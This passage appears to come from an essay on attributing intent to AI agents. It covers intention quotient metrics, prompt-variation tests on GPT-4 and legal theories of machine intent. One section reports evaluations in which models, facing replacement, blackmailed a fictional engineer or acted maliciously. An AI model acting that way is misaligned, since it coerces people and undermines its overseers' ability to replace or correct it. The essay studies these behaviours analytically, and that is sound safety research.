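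The answers would be relevant to law as well as psychology, because English judges mostly leave the meaning of "intend" to juries. If most participants said that the parent in the second version intended the death, Ashton could still give programs a stricter definition, but he could not defend it as a reflection of what juries would probably decide.

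## Attributing intent to AI agents

An investigator can often run the same program again in a slightly different situation and see what changes. No experimenter can do this with a real parent by putting them back at the window with the stairs clear. Ashton's condition is also easy to turn into a procedure for machines. The investigator lists the actions the machine could have taken, estimates the chance of harm under each, and checks whether its choice made the harm more likely.

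### Scope and intention quotient

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023) build two measures from this comparison in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*. They model the machine's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which lists every possible situation and gives the probability of moving from one to another after each action. Software then finds the policies most and least likely to lead to some event, such as a collision. *P*max and *P*min are the probabilities of the event under those two policies, and *P* is its probability under the machine's actual policy.

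Scope of agency = *P*max − *P*min

Intention quotient = (*P* − *P*min) / (*P*max − *P*min)

The quotient is 1 if the machine does as much as it can to bring the event about and 0 if it does as much as it can to prevent it. For an unavoidable event, the quotient is undefined because the scope, which is the divisor, is zero.

An investigator chooses thresholds for both measures. In their driving example, Cano Córdoba and colleagues find evidence of intentional behaviour if the quotient is at least 0.75 and evidence of non-intentional behaviour if it is at most 0.25. Both findings also require a scope of at least 0.5. In all other cases, the verdict is "not enough evidence". The table applies these thresholds to some earlier examples.

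| Choice | Lowest and highest chance of death | Chance under the choice | Scope | Quotient | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon picks the second operation | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.125 | Non-intentional |
| Parent throws the child, tall building | 0.95 and 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 1 | Not enough evidence |
| Parent leaves the child, lower building | 0.6 and 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | Not enough evidence |
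| Assassin fires from far away | 0 and 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | Not enough evidence |

In several ways this improves on implicit aim, which is present whenever the quotient is above zero. The surgeon no longer intends her patient's death just because a slightly safer operation existed. A self-driving car can leave the garage without intending to hit a pedestrian, because its policy is nowhere near as dangerous as driving straight at one, which it could have done. The parent who chose a 96% risk over a 95% one doesn't intend the harm either, because the scope threshold allows for small differences in risk and Ashton's formula does not.

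However, like any minimum difference in probability, this tolerance also rules out intent for the assassin. Lowering the scope threshold to 0.01 would attribute intent to both him and the parent in the tall building.

The scope threshold that Cano Córdoba and colleagues added avoids a problem with the simpler definition they begin with. That definition is for a machine that knows everything about its surroundings, and it treats the machine's behaviour as evidence that it intended an event if its policy makes the event as likely as possible. Every policy does that when the event is unavoidable, so the machine's behaviour would be evidence that it intended every harm it could not prevent, which is the reverse of Ashton's principle.

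### A collision on an icy road

In the driving example, a car hits a pedestrian at a crossing where a parked truck had blocked the view and the road was slippery. The model of the scene has about 120,000 situations, and at each step the car can brake, accelerate or coast. Cano Córdoba and colleagues leave out policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres, since it would be unfair to compare the car with one that hardly moves.

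In the accident itself, the car's quotient was 0.73 but its scope was only 0.18. The car could have done little to change the chance of a collision, so the result was inconclusive. Cano Córdoba and colleagues then varied the ice, the truck and the pedestrian's caution, and added collision scenes in batches of five.

| Scenes analysed | Average quotient | Average scope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the accident) | 0.73 | 0.18 |
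| 6 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| 11 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 21 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Both measures reached their thresholds at 21 scenes, which the method counts as evidence that the car was trying to hit the pedestrian. A second car finished with a quotient of 0.14, which is evidence of the opposite. A third was still at 0.53 after the limit of 100 scenes, so it received no verdict.

The extra scenes changed the first car's scope much more than its quotient. Its policy had looked suspicious from the start, but on an icy road an innocent policy might have led to much the same outcome. Looking at scenes where braking would have worked is like asking what the hateful parent would have done if the stairs had been clear. This is a good way to learn about an aim that the actual choice could not reveal, and it only makes sense if the agent may have had that aim all along.

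Even so, a high quotient does not prove that the car intended a collision. A car designed only to save time might brake as little as possible and score just as highly, much as the insurance bomber makes the passengers' deaths exactly as likely as his payment. Cano Córdoba and colleagues also concede that their method leaves out what the machine believes, which is partly why they claim only incomplete evidence of intent. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) restates the two measures with the same caution. When a machine's actions have little effect on the result, the conclusion is that there is too little evidence of intent, not that the machine had no intent.

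### Changing one sentence in a prompt

It is hard to calculate a quotient for a language model because nobody has a complete list of the situations it may face or the replies it could give. Ward and colleagues avoid this problem with a version of the guarantee test that relies only on behaviour. The evaluator guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent then acts differently. A change in behaviour is evidence that the agent intended the outcome.

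The test is easiest to follow in CoinRun, a video game in which a player runs right, avoiding obstacles, to collect a coin. Researchers trained a program on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they then put the coin directly in front of it, the program still carried on to the end of the level. Ward and colleagues conclude that the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. A program trained with coins in many different places did change course, so it did intend to get the coin. On the original levels, nobody could have told the two programs apart, because reaching the end always meant getting the coin.

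In 2024, Ward and colleagues tried the same approach on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. A user wrote that they might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call the emergency services and not to treat themselves. When the prompt added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended an aspirin for anyone not allergic to it. The advice changed once help was guaranteed, which Ward and colleagues take as evidence that GPT-4 intended its first reply to get the user to seek help.

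In another test, they told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana", and it began hinting at a long yellow fruit. It stopped when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple.

Now suppose the instructions had stated from the beginning that the user would say "banana" at the end of the conversation whatever happened, and GPT-4 had dropped hints anyway. Adding that guarantee again should not change the replies, so the test would detect no intent, whether the hints were an attempt to get the user to say the word or just chatter about breakfast. To tell these apart, the evaluator would have to remove the guarantee from the prompt and see whether the hints changed.

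Prompts are also an imprecise way to fix an outcome. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had been trying to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the user named it, or that the name may have led GPT-4 to put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful. Under either explanation, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user knew how to make C-4.

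In a more recent experiment, Gervais and Nay treated persistence as evidence of purpose (*The Phantom Agent*, 2026). They gave an AI agent the task of building a web server with a login system, then sabotaged the work with missing software, file permission errors and corrupted settings. In 50 trials, the agent never swapped its goal for an easier one, and when it gave up, it reported that the obstacles had stopped it. Gervais and Nay compare this with the way courts infer purpose from someone who keeps adapting to get what they want. They add that an agent may have a purpose even when circumstances make success impossible.

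This is less impressive than it sounds, since the agent was pursuing a goal it had just been given. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, also generated and ran the experiments and made the preliminary evaluation, with little human steering. Unavoidable results pose a further problem, because an agent has no obstacles to overcome if the result is coming anyway. Persistence could still be evidence of intent if the agent's own attempt failed. Suppose a hospital program gave a dying patient a lethal dose, the dose did not work, and the program tried another drug. It would be hard to doubt that the program was trying to kill the patient, even if the patient had only minutes to live.

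### Scenarios with few ways out

Some evaluations deliberately leave a model with few options. *Agentic Misalignment* (Anthropic, 2025) reported tests of 16 leading models from several developers. Each model worked for a fictional company, with a harmless business goal and the ability to send emails and read sensitive information. The researchers then confronted it with a plan to replace it or a change in the company's direction that conflicted with its goal.

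Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* quotes a scenario from Anthropic's report on its Claude 4 models, in which emails implied that Claude Opus 4 would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often tried to blackmail the engineer. beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment*, which reprints Anthropic's highlights, says that in later tests models from every developer sometimes turned to malicious behaviour when it was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals.

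The models had a choice despite the phrase "the only way", because a model could leave the emails alone and accept being replaced. The engineer would then face no threat, so by Ashton's condition a model that sends a threat shows an implicit aim at the blackmail. Under his rule about means, which doesn't rely on implicit aim, a model that uses blackmail to avoid replacement directly intends the blackmail.

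These scenarios are therefore closer to the case of the bank clerk, who could have refused to open the safe but would have been killed for it. They are unlike the tall building case, where the child is equally likely to die whichever option the parent takes. It also matters to specify the victim. If replacement harms the model, then every option harms somebody, but the harm to the engineer would still be avoidable, just as the tram driver could have avoided killing A by killing B.

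The tests also offer some evidence about the models' reasons. Conffab's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) reproduces a chart of four conditions: only a threat to the model, only a conflict over its goal, both, and neither. The chart shows no problem in the last condition and a warning in each of the others. An evaluator who removed only the threat might find that the bad behaviour continued and wrongly conclude that self-preservation played no part in it. That would repeat the mistake about Louis, who would still plant his bomb if either one of his two victims were certain to die anyway. To avoid this mistake, the evaluator has to remove both reasons together.

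Another variation would be to tell the model that nothing can stop the replacement. If it then stopped making threats, the impossibility test would suggest that it had been making them to save itself. The model's intent also depends on whether it believes the story. If it thinks the engineer is fictional, it may expect that none of its options would hurt anyone, and then it does not intend to harm a real person. The result would still be worrying, because the model might mistake a real engineer for a fictional one.

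When every option in an evaluation causes the same harm, the model's choice doesn't show whether it wanted that harm. Suppose a model manages a hospital's power during a failure and must switch off one of two circuits. Both supply the same patient's ventilator, and the patient will die whichever it chooses. The evaluator could then add a third circuit that supplies only the car park lights. A model that switched off the lights in that version probably didn't want to kill the patient in the original one. If it still cut power to the ventilator, even though this saved no time or effort, there would be good reason to worry about its intent in both versions.

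### Agents that remove their own options

Ashton worried that a program might narrow its own future choices to one, as the delivery drone did by dumping its battery. The drone still had a choice when it dumped the battery, so an investigator can judge that decision instead of the glide that followed.

Ashton's notion of ulterior intent can take the inquiry back further still. An agent has ulterior intent for a result if it meets two requirements:

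1. It can foresee a situation at some later time in which it would intend the result by acting in a certain way.
2. It is already committed to acting in that way if the situation arises.

Ashton takes the idea from the legal scholar Child, who describes two hunters agreeing that one of them will shoot whatever comes out of the bushes. If the shooter will not know whether it is a person, a death would be reckless. If they agree that he should shoot even if he recognises a person, he will intend to kill. The hunters' present intent therefore depends on what the shooter will know and intend when he pulls the trigger.

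The later time to examine is the last moment at which the agent could still have affected the outcome, which for the drone is when it dumps the battery. The second requirement is easier to establish for software than for people. Once a developer has stopped training a program and fixed its policy, the program will respond the same way whenever the situation comes up. The drone could therefore have had ulterior intent to enter the forbidden airspace before it took off.

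Ashton thinks that under the Criminal Attempts Act a program with such a policy would already be committing an attempt when someone deployed it, and he compares this to the "pre-crime" of *Minority Report*. This probably goes too far, because the Act requires a step that is "more than merely preparatory", and a program waiting for an unlikely situation may not have taken one. But developers can use the idea even if no crime has occurred. Ashton suggests having a program plan ahead so that it never reaches a position where every option breaks the law. Computer scientists already have techniques for finding similar dead ends, which they call deadlocks.

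Cano Córdoba and colleagues' method would also have trouble with an agent that makes an outcome unavoidable itself, because the method averages the scope over every situation leading up to the event. Suppose the drone's flight has ten steps and it dumps its battery at the first. Its scope is 1 at that step and 0 at the other nine, so its average is 0.1. That is far below the threshold of 0.5, so an investigator using the method would find too little evidence, even though the drone had complete control when it dumped the battery. The earlier an agent makes the outcome unavoidable, the lower its average scope. An investigator should instead look for the step at which the scope dropped.

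An agent can remove an option for some reason other than to cause what follows. If the battery had caught fire over a playground, the drone might have dumped it to protect the children, knowing that it would then have to glide through forbidden airspace. Implicit aim would be present in that choice too, so applying the formula to the earlier choice would still attribute too many intentions. We would still need to know the drone's purpose in dumping the battery.

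### Whether the law needs a machine's intent

Some lawyers would prefer to avoid the question of whether AI agents have intentions. In a 2024 essay cited by Gervais and Nay, *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin compare AI programs to agents that have no intentions but create risks for people. They note that the law can ascribe an intention to such agents or hold someone to a standard of behaviour, usually reasonableness.

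If AI programs have no intentions, they intend no outcome, avoidable or not. Whether the outcome was avoidable would still affect whether anyone behaved unreasonably. A program that has to choose between two equally deadly options does nothing unreasonable by picking one. But a company may have acted unreasonably by putting the program where it would face that choice, especially if a human operator could have found a third option.

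Gervais and Nay think AI systems can behave in ways the law should treat as intentional, whether or not they have minds. They see legal intent as a tool for allocating responsibility, and point out that courts already attribute intent to corporations. They propose five factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional:

- how independently it acts
- whether it persists with a goal
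- whether it leads people to rely on it
- how hard its behaviour is to explain
- how risky the setting is

Whether an AI agent can be said to intend a result may depend on the area of law, but responsibility always falls on the people who build, deploy or use the system. Gervais and Nay reject attributing a guilty mind to the machine itself, because nobody can meaningfully blame or punish it. In criminal law, they would instead ask whether the people who deployed it were reckless.

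None of the five factors concerns whether the system could have avoided the result. A hospital program choosing between two equally deadly drugs could score the same on all five as one choosing between a deadly drug and a safe one. The factors may help a court decide whether to treat a system's conduct as intentional, but the court would need something else to decide which results the system intended.

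Elsewhere in their article, they do quote a rule that compares alternatives. Under this rule of American product liability, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced its foreseeable risks. The rule closely resembles Ashton's condition, but it compares designs instead of actions. Nobody infers from a defect that the manufacturer wanted its customers to get hurt. The condition seems better suited to defining a defect than to defining intent.

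Ashton still thinks even machines that never plan can have intent. In *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, he and the psychologist Matija Franklin compare programs that learn by trial and error to people acting on fast, intuitive habits. People can act intentionally out of habit, without deliberating. Ashton and Franklin trace a program's aims to the rewards that shaped its behaviour, and suggest that such a program may count as intentional only when we consider it together with the environment it learned in.

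For an AI agent trained with rewards, the result has to be avoidable during training. Suppose a developer gives a warehouse robot 10 points whenever a gate shuts. If a timer shuts the gate at the end of every training run, the robot earns those points whatever it does. It cannot learn from them to prefer one action to another, so nothing it learns to do is for the sake of shutting the gate. This is the best case so far for the view that nobody can intend an unavoidable result.

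Now suppose that during training the gate shuts only if the robot presses a button, so the robot learns to press it. The developer then installs the robot in a warehouse where a timer will shut the gate at the same moment anyway. The robot still presses the button. The result is now unavoidable, so that choice alone would show no implicit aim. But the robot presses the button because doing so used to shut the gate, much as Jones carried the poisoned drink through after reading Black's message. If we judge the robot together with its training, it intends to shut the gate.

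Ashton and Franklin also suggest identifying an agent's aims by what would disappoint it. Their test, taken from Duff and similar to Kenny's question, is whether the action would be a failure without the result. Many learning programs keep an estimate of the reward they expect, so an investigator could check whether the reward falls short of it when the result does not occur. This check would correctly find that the robot that learned to press the button aimed to shut the gate. But it would also attribute that aim to the robot trained with the timer, which had never done anything to shut the gate but would lose its 10 points if the gate jammed.
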